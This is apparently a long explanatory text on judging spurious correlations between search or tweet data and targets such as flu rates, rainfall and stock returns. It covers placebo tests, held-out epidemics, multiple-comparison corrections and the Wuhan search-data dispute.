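The training data covered 128 weeks in each region. The researchers fitted each model to 96 of these weeks and calculated the correlation between its estimates and the CDC figures for the other 32. They did this four times, holding out different weeks each time, which gave each query 36 correlations across the nine regions.

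The researchers combined the correlations by converting each correlation r into arctanh(r) and averaging the results. This gives more weight to very high correlations than an ordinary average does. For example, the ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.70, but the average of their converted values corresponds to a correlation of 0.77.

How well this scoring caught one-off events depended on which weeks were hidden together, which the researchers do not specify. With one query in the model, fitting a line hardly changes the correlation, so the procedure amounts to measuring the query's correlation separately in four groups of weeks. The 128 weeks covered four seasons, or 32 weeks per season, so groups of consecutive weeks would have roughly matched the seasons. Suppose one season's peak was three times as high as each of the others, and searches for a film had a correlation of 0.95 with flu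 in that season and none in the rest. The film's combined score would correspond to a correlation of only 0.43 if each group was a season, but about 0.82 if the groups mixed weeks from all four seasons and the peaks were narrow.

The researchers also left out the weeks outside the flu season, because the CDC published no figures for them. If a query followed flu every winter but also surged every July, the July surges would not have lowered its score.

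### What nine regions could rule out

Requiring a query to fit all nine regions protected well against local coincidences, but not against national events or the winter calendar. In the burst model, if all nine regions peaked together, a national event would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching all nine peaks, the same as its chance of matching one.

Differences in timing between regions give limited help in detecting false matches, because flu seasons are long. Suppose a region's epidemic has a standard deviation of four weeks within a 32-week season, and national searches for some other subject follow a curve of the same shape. If the searches peak two weeks before or after the epidemic, their correlation with it is 0.89. At four weeks it is 0.60. The regions' epidemics would have to peak about a month apart for searches about a national event to correlate poorly with some of them.

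### The list of queries

After ranking the queries, the researchers had to decide how many to use. They started with the search share of the top query, added the next query's share each time, and measured how well each total followed flu in the hidden weeks. The total for the top 45 queries followed it best.

The steep drop after "oscar nominations", the 81st query, occurred partly because the model added the queries together and gave the total a single weight. A popular query therefore counted for more than a rare one, and the model could not reduce its influence separately. The table groups the 100 best queries by subject, and the volume columns give each group's share of all searches for those queries.

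| Subject | Queries in top 45 | Volume | Queries in next 55 | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications of flu and their symptoms | 15 | 20.4% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Remedies for colds and flu | 10 | 5.2% | 7 | 5.4% |
| Symptoms of flu | 9 | 5.1% | 7 | 3.8% |
| Names for flu | 4 | 3.7% | 6 | 0.3% |
| Antibiotics and antiviral drugs | 4 | 6.6% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Related diseases and their symptoms | 3 | 8.3% | 5 | 4.5% |
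| Unrelated to flu | 0 | 0% | 19 | 28.4% |

The 19 unrelated queries averaged about 2.4 times the search volume of the other 36 in their group. Unlike a simple total, LASSO could have reduced the weight of "oscar nominations" separately.

The top 45 queries included no unrelated ones, which is reassuring about false matches from one-off events, but less so about queries that match only because they rise in the same season as flu. Only four of the 45 queries were names for flu, and the largest group concerned complications. People may search for many of these topics whenever winter illnesses are common, whether or not the cause is flu.

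### The test on 42 later weeks

Google's researchers rightly kept the most recent data, from 42 weeks between 18 March 2007 and 11 May 2008, out of every earlier step. The final model's correlation with the CDC figures averaged 0.90 in the training weeks and 0.97 in the new ones, where it ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 across the regions. In Utah, the researchers compared the model with state figures and found a correlation of 0.90.

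The model did better on the 42 new weeks than on the data used to fit it, which is unusual. In the Mid-Atlantic region, for example, the correlation was 0.85 over the 128 training weeks and 0.96 over the new ones. The test was probably easier because the new weeks contained only one full flu season. The estimates had to rise and fall at the right time but did not have to get the relative sizes of several epidemics right.

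Nine regions and 42 weeks give 378 data points, but for most purposes they amount to one held-out occurrence. Testing on that occurrence was a real check on whether the model had fitted one-off events. But it was another winter epidemic, so the test could not show how well the model would work if flu arrived in summer.

A high correlation also does not show that the estimates are at the right level. If the model had reported twice the true rate every week, the correlation would have been 1. A held-out test should therefore also measure the average error in the target's units, especially for a service like this one, which later overestimated flu.

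### Rain and flu in the same tweets

Lampos later compared a target that recurs often with one that occurred once. He used tweets to estimate daily rainfall in five British cities and flu rates in three regions of England and Wales, with the same selection method for both. He took the candidate terms for each target from web pages about the subject.

| | Rainfall | Flu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2009 to June 2010 | June 2009 to April 2010 |
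| Tweets | 8.5 million | About 50 million |
| Occurrences | Many wet days and spells | One large epidemic |
| Candidates | 2,159 single words and 930 pairs | 2,044 single words and 1,678 pairs |
| Test | Six blocks of two consecutive months | Five groups of shuffled days |
| Single words selected per round | 4 to 28 | 62 to 108 |
| Share of resamples required for a single word | 75–100% | 50–62.5% |
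| Typical error, relative to the target's standard deviation | 67% | 36% |

In each rainfall round, Lampos used half of the hidden two-month block to choose the share of resamples a term had to appear in, and the other half to test the result. The last row of the table shows the results for single words and pairs together, which gave the lowest error for both targets.

The flu estimates look much better than the rainfall estimates, but the terms selected for rainfall make more sense than those selected for flu. In the round that tested October 2009, the method selected 26 words and pairs for rainfall, and about 19 of them were clearly about the weather. "Puddl" had one of the largest weights, and "sunni" had a negative weight. A few others, such as "suburb" and "air travel", looked accidental.

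For flu, one round selected 90 single words. They included "cough", "throat" and "nurs", but also "cruis", "metro", "troop" and "wikipedia". "Flu" was not selected. The word with the largest weight was "irrig", which Lampos connects with washing out wounds. Pairs of words did better, with "confirm swine" at the top. Lampos cautioned that terms selected from data with only one significant flu period could not be considered very general.

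A more flexible method reduced the error in the flu estimates, but the words it relied on were no more relevant to flu. Lampos combined many decision trees, each of which estimates the flu rate from a series of yes-or-no tests on word frequencies. The error was 11% lower than with the resampled LASSO. The list of most important words in one round included "member", "school", "site" and "summer". When the days are shuffled, a method that better recognises the time of year will score better.

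The rainfall test was harder to pass by coincidence. In one training set, 716 of 1,515 daily records were rainy. There were fewer independent occurrences than that, because wet days come in spells and the cities often share the same weather. But the frequency of a film title would still have had to rise and fall with the rain repeatedly, in different months and cities.

The test also showed that relevant words can be unreliable. In the worst round, "flood" appeared as often on dry days as on wet ones, and "rain" appeared 68% as often, presumably because people were discussing the forecast or the previous day's weather. The larger rainfall errors therefore reflect a difficult target and a stricter test, not a worse choice of terms.

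Lampos argued from this comparison that tracking should become easier as the number of distinguishable peaks increases. The result supports the argument but doesn't show that the number of peaks caused the difference, because rain is also easier for people to notice than flu and the two studies used different tests. A cleaner experiment would select terms for rainfall using one wet spell, then two, then ten, and count the unrelated words selected each time.

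Lampos recommends using official data with many peaks and troughs. The troughs matter because a word that stays popular after an epidemic ends will lose its correlation with the target. One year of rainfall data can contain many of both, but British flu normally has one main season a year, so an analyst needs several years of data. Lampos had been collecting tweets only since June 2009.

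## Testing with targets and terms that cannot be related

When there is no further occurrence to hold out, an analyst can still use a placebo test to measure how good a match the search produces by chance. The test reruns the analysis with a false target, or with candidate terms unrelated to the real target. If the search finds equally good matches for an invented epidemic, its match with the real epidemic is weak evidence.

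### The procedure

A placebo test with false targets has five steps:

1. Make a false target with the same length and general shape as the real one.
2. Run the whole analysis on it, including the smoothing, the selection of terms and the choice of settings.
3. Record the best correlation, or whatever other result the study reports.
4. Repeat with many more false targets.
5. Count how many of them did at least as well as the real target.

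The p-value is the number of false targets that did at least as well as the real one, plus one, divided by the total number of false targets plus one. If 3 of 99 false targets did at least as well, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04.

Step 2 is the one analysts are most likely to shorten, by testing only the final terms against the false targets. Suppose a study has eight independent observations and 47,193 unrelated stems. The stem that best fits the real target would reach a correlation of 0.9 with only about one false target in 860, so a correlation of 0.9 with the real target would look impressive. But if the analyst searches all the stems again for each false target, the best match is typically about 0.97, and 0.9 looks poor. The second comparison is the fair one because the stem for the real target was also chosen by searching all of them.

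### False targets in Google Correlate

For several years, anyone could run such a test on Google's own data with Google Correlate, a public tool that Google has since closed. *Google Correlate Whitepaper* (Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues, 2011) introduced the tool, which extended the method behind Google Flu Trends to any target. Users uploaded a weekly series, or one figure for each American state, and received up to 100 search terms with the highest correlations. According to *Nearest Neighbor Search in Google Correlate* (Vanderkam and Schonberger, 2013), the tool searched millions of series in less than 200 milliseconds.

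In *Quantifying the Search Behaviour of Different Demographics Using Google Correlate*, Letchford, Preis and Moat (2016) uploaded each US state's birth rate to Google Correlate. The search terms with the highest correlations were mostly about pregnancy and babies, and those with the most negative correlations were mostly about cats. To see whether chance could explain this, they created and uploaded 1,000 false maps of the United States.

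Neighbouring states tend to have similar birth rates, so the false maps needed the same property. Letchford and colleagues counted how many borders one must cross to get from one state to another, and estimated from the real data how quickly similarity fell with that distance. In their fitted model, the correlation is 0.58 between adjacent states and 0.45 between states two borders apart. They then compared the real matches with those for the false maps rank by rank, from the best to the 31st.

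All the birth-rate terms passed at the 5% level except "baby car seat", which just missed with a p-value of 0.051. The results for infant mortality were mixed. Terms about credit, loans and sexually transmitted diseases, which were more common in states with high mortality, passed. The terms most common in states with low mortality, such as "red cabbage salad" and "simple frosting", did no better than chance, even though they had a recognisable theme. When Letchford and colleagues asked people to name the list's main topic, 48% answered "food".

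### Random series with high correlations

*Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data*, by Jesse Richman and Ryan Roberts, measures the risk more broadly. Richman and Roberts uploaded six kinds of random series, about 500 of each, to Google Correlate. Any match had to be a coincidence, because a random number generator has no connection with what people search for.

Four kinds had 50 values, one for each state. The first had a uniform distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely. The second had a normal distribution, and the third a gamma distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. In the fourth, neighbouring states had similar values. The other two kinds were weekly series of 630 values. One kind was random walks. In the other, each value was the sum of the latest 53 random draws, so the series kept returning to their average.

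| Random series | Share with at least one match above 0.6 | Level that 95% of best matches stayed below |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 50 states | 22% | 0.64 |
| Normal, 50 states | Less than a third | 0.66 |
| Gamma, 50 states | 97% | 0.82 |
| Random walk, 630 weeks | 99% | 0.97 |

The best match averaged 0.87 for random walks and 0.71 for gamma series. Gamma series probably match easily because a few extreme states dominate the correlation, much as a single epidemic dominates a flu series. On average, the highest of 50 gamma values accounts for about a quarter of the series' variation, compared with about a tenth for normal values. A search term that happens to be popular in that one state is therefore already partly correlated with the series.

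Richman and Roberts conclude that even a correlation of 0.96 is probably too low to be statistically significant if the target behaves like a random walk. About one random walk in twenty had a match of 0.97 or higher, so more than one in twenty would have reached 0.96. This significance threshold applies to 630-week random walks and the terms in Google Correlate. It would be different for a flu series that returns to a low level every summer, or for a record of only 24 weeks.

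One of their random walks also produced a list of 90 terms with correlations of at least 0.9353, many of them about pregnancy. That list would have looked very convincing if the series had been a real birth rate.

Google Correlate did not show correlations below 0.6, which limits what the experiment can measure. The average best match for uniform series, 0.63, covers only the 22% that had a match above 0.6, so the average for all uniform series must be lower. The 95% levels are more reliable because they depend only on the best-matching 5% of series, and more than 5% of every kind had a match above 0.6. Ordinary users also saw only the high correlations, not how many terms had fallen below the cut-off.

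Letchford and colleagues built the similarity between neighbouring states into their false maps, so Richman and Roberts seem mistaken when they object that the test probably did not preserve it. But Richman and Roberts are right on the more general point that a placebo test gives the correct threshold only if the false targets resemble the real one.

### Ways to make a false target

An analyst can generate any number of random series but has to decide what shape to give them. In Google Correlate, a correlation of 0.80 would be far above the 95% level for normally distributed values but below the average for random walks. Shuffling the real target's values is an especially poor choice for an epidemic because it destroys the smooth curve. Among 47,193 unrelated stems with normally distributed values, the best match for 168 shuffled days would have a correlation of only about 0.31, so almost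 any match with the real curve would look significant.

A false target made by moving the real curve to different dates keeps the curve's shape and can be compared with events that people actually discussed. The new dates must not overlap with the old ones, or genuine flu words will match the false target as well. If a January epidemic is moved to July, winter terms such as "high school basketball" no longer match it, so the real target does better than the false one even if all its best terms are seasonal. Moving the curve by exactly a year avoids that problem but usually puts it in another flu season, when genuine flu terms rise too.

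The third option is to correlate the unshifted target with the terms' frequencies from the same months of another year. This suits an epidemic at a time of year that usually has little flu. For example, "latitud" would probably correlate highly with the July 2009 flu curve even in tweets from July 2010, because the festival is annual. That would show that the word can match the curve without an epidemic. But each extra year of tweets provides only one such test.

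### How little a short window allows

A short record leaves few places to move the target. Lampos's tweets cover 24 weeks, or 168 days, so a 30-day hump has only five or six positions that don't overlap (168/30 = 5.6), including the real one. Even if the match is best at the real position, the p-value is about one in six, so this test could not have produced a significant result with those tweets.

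Moving the 30-day hump one day at a time through the 168 days gives 139 positions (168 − 30 + 1) and an apparent minimum p-value of 1/139. But shifting the hump by one day compares it with almost the same tweets, so most of these positions are near-copies of one another. A minimum of 1/139 would be justified only if the epidemic was equally likely to fall on any day, and 168 days are too few to check that.

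Generating 1,000 artificial humps does not help either, because all the matches still come from the same five or six stretches of tweets. To bring the minimum down to one in twenty, the analyst needs 20 separate positions, which requires 600 days of tweets with no other epidemic in them.

### Debt, colour and Moon Patrol

An analyst can also keep the real target and replace the terms with unrelated ones. The best-known use of such placebo terms is in a dispute about the stock market.

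Preis, Moat and Stanley (2013), in *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends*, tested whether searches could predict the Dow Jones index of American shares. They chose 98 terms, mostly connected with finance, some of which came from a Google service that suggested related words. For each term, they simulated a trader following a simple rule. If people had searched for the term more in a week than in the preceding few weeks, the trader sold the index at the start of the next week and bought it back a week later. If people had searched less, the trader bought first and sold a week later.

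The best term was "debt". With a three-week average for comparison, the rule would have made a profit of 326% between January 2004 and February 2011, before trading costs. Buying and holding the index would have made 16%. Preis and colleagues suggested that worried investors look for information before they sell.

They also ranked the terms by their average result over six versions of the rule, compared with 10,000 simulations of random trading. "Debt" ranked first, at 2.31 standard deviations above the random average, followed by "color" at 2.22, "stocks" at 2.21 and "restaurant" at 1.70. A normally distributed score exceeds 2.31 about once in 96 tries, so one of 98 unrelated terms could be expected to do as well as "debt". This estimate is rough because it assumes that the terms are independent and doesn't account for the averaging over six versions, which makes high scores rarer.

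As further evidence, Preis and colleagues reported that the average score of all 98 terms was 0.60, which they found highly significant, and that terms more common in the *Financial Times*, relative to the web as a whole, tended to do better. But their tests treated the terms as separate observations, although every term was used to trade the same index over the same seven years. If many of the searches rose and fell together, they led to the same trades.

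Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, replied by testing 400 placebo terms: 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games. They applied the same rule, with a ten-week average, to a fund that follows the S&P 500, another American share index. They calculated each term's t-statistic, which is the average weekly return divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by the square root of the number of weeks. If the terms are unrelated to the index, about 5% of the t-statistics should be above 1.95 or below −1.95.

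| List | Best three terms and their t-statistics |
|---|---|
| Illnesses | bone cancer 2.4, gout 2.2, alopecia 2.2 |
| Classic cars | Shelby GT 500 2.4, Alfa Romeo Spider 1.7, Iso Grifo 1.7 |
| Arcade games | Moon Patrol 2.7, Crystal Castles 2.4, Street Fighter 2.3 |
| Terms used by Preis and colleagues | investment 2.0, Nasdaq 2.0, bonds 1.9 |

A longer list is more likely to contain a high score, so the fairest comparison is between the finance terms and the arcade games, whose lists are about the same length, and the games did better. "Debt" was not among the top three finance terms in this version of the test. "Moon Patrol" kept its high score over a wider range of averaging periods than "debt" did, which shows that a result can persist across different settings and still be a coincidence.

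Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also objected to choosing terms with hindsight. After the financial crisis of 2008, "debt" was an obvious word to try, but an investor in 2004 had no particular reason to pick it. As a further placebo test, to catch programming errors, they recommend replacing first the prices and then the search data with random series. If the strategy still makes money, the program probably contains a mistake, such as using next week's data.

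They got nothing useful from any of the four lists with a more sophisticated trading system, but the system did make a profit with other search terms and suitable shares. In a follow-up, *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014) tested whether those searches contained any predictive information that past prices did not. The system earned 0.183% a week from search data alone, 0.169% from past prices alone and 0.171% from both, so adding searches to prices made practically no difference.

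### Later evidence on the stock market

Preis, Moat and Stanley's group has published its own test with an unrelated topic. In *Quantifying Wikipedia Usage Patterns Before Stock Market Moves*, Moat, Curme and colleagues (2013) studied how often people viewed Wikipedia pages about finance. In a later review, *Searching Choices*, Moat, Olivola and colleagues (2016) report that increases in views of pages about companies in the Dow Jones index tended to precede market falls, while views of pages about actors and filmmakers showed no such relationship.

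This is compatible with the success of "Moon Patrol", because the two studies made different comparisons. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed looked at the best terms in each list, and some unrelated terms will always do well. The Wikipedia study compared the returns for whole topics, so it supports a claim that finance pages as a group contain some information, but not a claim about a single word that came top of a list.

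The group also addressed the objection to choosing terms by hand. Warwick Business School's *Google searches hold key to future market crashes* (2014) describes a study in which an algorithm used the text of Wikipedia to sort words into topics. Of a wide range of topics, including food, architecture and cricket, only business and politics produced returns significantly higher than random trading. Preis said the relationship had weakened in recent years, possibly because automated traders had begun to use internet data.

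Zhong and Raghib (2019), in *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, reran the "debt" rule on weekly data from January 2008 to March 2017. The rule made 95%, compared with 61% for holding the index, and random trading had about a 12% chance of doing better than the rule. But the rule was effective only between late 2008 and mid-2010, during and just after the financial crisis that had made "debt" an obvious choice of search term.

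Zhong and Raghib's own strategy used Google Correlate to select new terms every week and made 499%. The chance of doing better by random trading was less than one in 1,000. They regard this as support for the general claim that searches can predict the market. However, their placebo replaced the final decisions to buy or sell with coin tosses and did not repeat the search for a good strategy, so the true probability of a coincidence could be higher.

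### Zombies and random curves

Bodnar and Salathé (2013), in *Validating Models for Disease Detection Using Twitter*, tested flu models with placebo terms and artificial data. They collected 239 million American tweets from 34 weeks in 2011–12 and made three sets. The first contained all the tweets, the second only those with words such as "flu", "cough" or "fever", and the third only those with "zombie", "zed", "undead" or "living dead". They took the 1,000 most common words from each set as candidates. For a fourth set of candidates, they generated 1,000 wavy curves with random wavelengths and added noise.

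They then tried four methods of estimating the official flu rate and tested each by repeatedly hiding a random tenth of the weeks. The table shows the average correlation between the estimates and the official rate.

| Method | Flu tweets | All tweets | Zombie tweets | Random curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Best single word or curve | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
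| Regression on all 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Support vector regression, a more flexible model | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The number of zombie tweets was almost unrelated to flu. But when the method chose the best of 1,000 words from those tweets, that word tracked flu better than the best word from tweets about flu. The selection produced the correlation, so a placebo test has to include the selection step.

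Bodnar and Salathé suggest that the random curves did well because shuffled tests let the models fill in hidden weeks from neighbouring weeks. They also tried training on nine American regions and testing on the tenth. In that test, the best random curve had an average correlation of 0.67 with flu, compared with 0.16 for the best word from flu tweets. The regions are poor substitutes for separate epidemics, because flu in the other nine regions predicted flu in the tenth with a correlation of at least 0.87 in nine of the ten cases.

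Bodnar and Salathé propose using such results as a baseline, because a model that does only slightly better with relevant tweets than with irrelevant ones has probably learned little from what people wrote. They also mention coincident events as a possible reason why the full set of tweets did so well, and they expect such matches to fail in other years. Their experiment used only one set of zombie tweets and one set of curves, so it shows that irrelevant data can score highly but not how often this happens. Calculating a p-value would require many random sets.

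### Correcting for the number of terms

The Bonferroni correction is a quicker way to allow for a large search. The analyst divides the acceptable chance of a false match, usually 0.05, by the number of tests. Richman and Roberts give the example of ten million terms, where each term would need a p-value below 0.05/10,000,000, or 0.000000005. If the p-values are correct, the chance that at least one unrelated term passes is then at most 5%.

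That condition is hard to meet with smooth series. The table shows the correlation a term would need if all values followed a normal distribution.

| Independent observations | Needed with 47,193 terms | Needed with ten million terms |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.998 |

If Lampos had treated the 168 days of tweets as independent, all twenty of his best stems would have passed the corrected significance test, including "weaslei" and "draco". They would also have passed with 24 independent observations. The test is too lenient in both cases because the individual p-values are far too small, and dividing 0.05 by the number of terms does not fix that. With eight observations, no stem would have passed, including "flu", which had a correlation of 0.9344.

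The correction is also too lenient if the analyst counts only some of the tests. Trying ten smoothing windows on 47,193 terms can mean up to 471,930 tests, even if the final report mentions only one window. Richman and Roberts are most suspicious of studies that do not disclose how many terms they examined and rejected. A seasonal match can pass any threshold, because the correction accounts only for chance matches.

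The correction is too strict when terms overlap, because it counts the thirteen film stems as thirteen separate tests. If all 47,193 stems came in groups of thirteen identical series, there would be about 3,630 separate tests, and with 24 observations the required correlation would fall from 0.80 to 0.75. A placebo test accounts for the overlap automatically, because it correlates each false target with the same overlapping terms.

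Analysts can also lower the correlation needed for significance by deciding what to test before they look at the data. The combined frequency of Lampos and Cristianini's 41 hand-picked flu terms is one series, so its correlation of 0.8556 needs only one test and no correction for multiple comparisons. With eight independent observations, an unrelated series would correlate that strongly about three times in 1,000, which is significant. "Latitud" had a higher correlation, 0.9367, but it was the best of 47,193 candidates, so it would have needed 0.99 to be significant.

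## Tracing a match to an event, and judging a target that occurred only once

A placebo test can show that a match is no better than chance, but not what people were talking about when the term peaked. To find that out, the analyst has to look at those days directly.

### How to trace a term

Lampos explained the puzzling stem "latitud" by looking for events around the date of the flu peak. It is safer to start from the term's own peak, which may fall on a different day:

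1. Plot the term's daily share without smoothing. Note the day it peaked and how long it stayed high.
2. Group the matched terms that peaked on the same days.
3. Search news archives and calendars of film releases, festivals, sports fixtures and school terms for those days.
4. Read a random sample of posts containing the term from the peak, and another from ordinary weeks. Search queries come without surrounding text, so look instead at related queries that rose at the same time.

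The Latitude festival lasted three days from 16 July. If the festival explains "latitud", most tweets containing the term should fall on those days or just before them, whereas use of a word about illness should rise and fall over weeks. The seven-day average that Lampos used would have blurred this difference.

Grouping terms helps with ambiguous stems. "Princ" alone could refer to the royal family, but next to "potter" and "hogwart" it plainly comes from the title of the Harry Potter film. Reading the tweets would show whether "latitud" meant the festival or the geographical term. Lampos matched terms to events by name and date, which is convincing for a festival that began on the day of the flu peak but less so for "graduat", which he labelled "Graduation (?)". He did not trace the terms LASSO selected to the lottery and other events that apparently lay behind them.

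Reading posts can also distinguish patients from people reacting to the news. *Assessment of the Early Detection of Anosmia and Ageusia Symptoms in COVID-19* found that the number of French tweets about loss of smell and taste in early 2020 rose and fell with the number of news articles on the subject, with no delay. The researchers reviewed the tweets by hand because the correlation could not show who was ill.

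### A system that looks for the news story

Thapen, Simmie and Hankin (2016), in *The early bird catches the term*, automated most of this procedure. They collected 96 million tweets with location data from England and Wales between February and October 2014. In each of 39 densely populated areas, they counted the daily tweets that mentioned any of 46 symptoms or illnesses, or a range of emotions. Their method has five steps:

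1. Raise an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above a seven-day average.
2. Measure the burst as (count − median)/MAD, where MAD is the median distance of the daily counts from their own median. Discard small bursts and those in which a few users wrote many of the tweets.
3. Compare the burst's tweets with tweets from the previous 28 days that mention the same symptom or emotion in the same area. Find the two words and two pairs of words whose frequency rose most significantly.
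4. Use each of these, and the original keyword, to search for news articles from the same days.
5. Keep a search term's articles only if they resemble one another and their headlines resemble those found with at least one other term.

On 2 April, for example, tweets about asthma surged in London. "Smog" and "air pollution" were unusually common in them, and the articles explained that dust from the Sahara had added to local pollution.

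The last step matters because a search can find a consistent story unrelated to the burst. When tweets expressing joy increased in Norwich on 23 February, a search for "joy" found several articles about the prime minister's "little cry of joy" over David Bowie's comments on Scottish independence. The tweets came from football supporters whose team had just beaten Tottenham. The system rejected the Bowie story because no other search term led to similar articles.

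The system raised 2,841 alarms, many of them false, and Thapen and colleagues evaluated 33. Of these, 26 had an identifiable cause, and for 21 of the 26, the tweets the system picked as a summary fully matched a human reader's explanation. The researchers used the same 33 alarms to choose the system's settings, and had picked some because they already knew of the events, so the system would probably do less well on new data.

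Their test for illness alarms was also lenient. They counted an alarm as confirmed if official data from doctors showed the symptom increasing at the time. A burst of tweets about vomiting in London on 20 April came from people who had eaten too much chocolate on Easter Sunday, but it counted as confirmed because it coincided with a rise in vomiting in the doctors' data.

### Three numerical checks

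Numerical checks can expose a coincidence even if nobody finds the event behind it. The simplest is to remove the weeks around the target's peak and recalculate the correlation. Here the invented five-week example continues for another five weeks, with a second, smaller wave of flu:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu rate | 20 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
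| "fever" | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Film title | 0 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Over all ten weeks, the correlation with flu is 0.97 for "fever" and 0.92 for the film title. Without weeks 2 to 4, it is 0.67 for "fever" and −0.19 for the film title. With only week 3 removed, the film title's correlation is still 0.56, because some people also tweeted about the film in weeks 2 and 4.

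The correlation for "fever" also falls, because random noise matters more when flu hardly changes. A fall alone therefore doesn't show that a term is a false match, and the analyst should compare it with the fall for words that are certainly about the illness. If the target was flat outside its one peak, the check can't be used, because there is no variation left to correlate with.

Another check compares places where the target peaked at different times. Suppose flu peaked on 1 July in one region, 15 July in a second and 29 July in a third. Searches for a symptom should also peak about two weeks apart, while searches for a new film should peak everywhere at once. The analyst can plot the term's peak date against the target's, with one point per region. A slope near 1 means the term followed the local epidemics, and a slope near 0 points to a national event or national news coverage. However,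 local coverage of local outbreaks can also produce a slope near 1.

The last check is whether the term rose more where the target was larger. If the flu rate rose by 60 in one region and by 30 in another, the share of tweets mentioning fever should rise roughly twice as much in the first, but there is no reason to expect the same of the share mentioning a film.

### Regional differences in practice

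In *Providing early indication of regional anomalies in COVID19 case counts in England* (2020), Yom-Tov, Lampos and colleagues compared regions to look for local outbreaks. They counted Bing searches in each local authority area for 25 symptoms listed by Public Health England, the national health agency. For each area, they found five others, all at least 50 kilometres away, whose search rates best predicted its own that week. They applied the same formula to the following week and measured how far actual searches exceeded the prediction. A television report that raised searches for "cough" across England would also raise the prediction, so most of its effect would cancel out.

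They then combined the excess searches for "cough" and "fever" into one score. The score performed best about a week ahead, with an area under the curve of 0.64. If one place was about to have an unusually large rise in cases and another was not, the first had the higher score 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute the modest result partly to Bing's market share of about 5% and to uneven testing for the virus.

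Ordinary correlations from the same study look much better but are weaker evidence. Yom-Tov and colleagues shifted searches for 13 keywords backwards and forwards in time to find the highest correlation with cases in each area. The median correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.78. But the best match for "pneumonia" had searches 34 days ahead of cases, and the best match for "fatigue" had them 13 days behind. When a record contains only one wave, shifting a series will line up almost any peak with it. Even "rash" reached 0.61, with searches eight days behind cases.

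### Explanations found after the fact

Something newsworthy happens every day, so an analyst who looks for an event behind a term will usually find one. The analyst can just as easily find a connection between the term and the target. Lampos may have been right to connect "irrig" with washing out wounds, but he probably would not have put the word on a list of flu symptoms beforehand.

To avoid this, people should judge the terms before anyone shows them the correlations:

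1. Take the 50 best-matching terms and 50 others at random.
2. Shuffle them and remove all dates and correlations.
3. Ask at least two people who have not seen the results to rate each term as related to the target, doubtful or unrelated, and to write down the connection.
4. Compare the ratings for the two sets.

If the raters call 30 of the best terms related but only 3 of the random ones, the selection process has picked out terms connected to the subject, but if they call 6 related in each set, it has not, however good the explanations sound. The ratings of the random terms also show how readily the raters call any term related. Blind rating cannot detect news-driven searching, because the terms involved are about the target.

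Attributing a match to an event should also lead to a prediction that could fail. For example, if the festival explains the match for "latitud", the tweets should mention bands and tents.

### What can replace a second occurrence

Sometimes no held-out occurrence exists, as with the first wave of a new disease. The analyst then has to rely on weaker evidence.

Regional timing can be strong evidence for a single term. If the target peaked in five regions in a clear order, an unrelated term whose regional peaks fell in random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching that order (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120). But among 47,193 unrelated stems, about 393 would match, so the test is most useful for a few terms that the analyst named beforehand.

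A known mechanism, such as sick people searching for their symptoms, shows that the target could have raised the use of a term, but not that it did so in this case. The analyst can test this when the mechanism implies how large the rise should be, by checking whether enough people were ill to account for it.

Fixing a prediction in advance means writing down the term, the direction of the change and the expected dates before looking at the data. This rules out matches found only by searching through thousands of terms, but a match can still happen by chance. In the earlier burst model, an unrelated term chosen beforehand had a 1 in 24 chance of matching a single peak.

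The only way to find out whether the link repeats is to wait for the target to occur again, and even then people may behave differently. Someone who searched for "cough" in December 2019 had not heard of COVID-19, unlike people searching during later waves. Waiting also helps if the target does not return, because the term may surge again without it, which would show that the term is not a reliable sign of the target.

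### Wuhan in August 2019

A dispute about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic illustrates these kinds of evidence. Nsoesie, Rader and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan China*, argued that the disease may have been spreading in Wuhan months before doctors identified it in December 2019. They counted cars at six hospitals in satellite photographs taken between January 2018 and April 2020, which gave 140 usable daily counts. They also obtained data on searches for "cough" and "diarrhea" from Baidu, China's main search engine.

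A smoothed curve through the car counts rose steeply from August 2019 and peaked in December. Searches for "diarrhea" also increased in August, unlike in earlier flu seasons, while searches for "cough" rose later. Nsoesie and colleagues suggested that mild digestive illness had come before more serious cases. They acknowledged that they could not confirm a link with the virus, and that unknown events can affect searches. They also considered the Military World Games in Wuhan, but noted that the games opened on 18 October, weeks after the searches had begun to rise.

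The first problem was the search term. Chen, Du and colleagues, in *Comment on “Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan China”*, could not reproduce the rise with either of two usual Chinese words for diarrhea. When they asked, they learned that the phrase used translates as "symptom of diarrhea". Rader told the BBC, for its fact-check *Coronavirus* (2020), that the team had chosen it partly because it was "the best match for confirmed cases". Those cases formed one large wave in early 2020, when the news was full of the disease, so the match gives little reason to read the phrase's rise the previous August as illness.

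The phrase also fails the regional check. Chen and colleagues found that searches for it rose across China in August, and that the increase was clearer nationally than in Wuhan. They did not identify the cause, but the national increase shows that the rise was not specific to the city. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint looking at hospital traffic and search engine data*, the virologist Paul Digard said that studying only Wuhan "forces the correlation" and that cities outside the province would have made a useful comparison.

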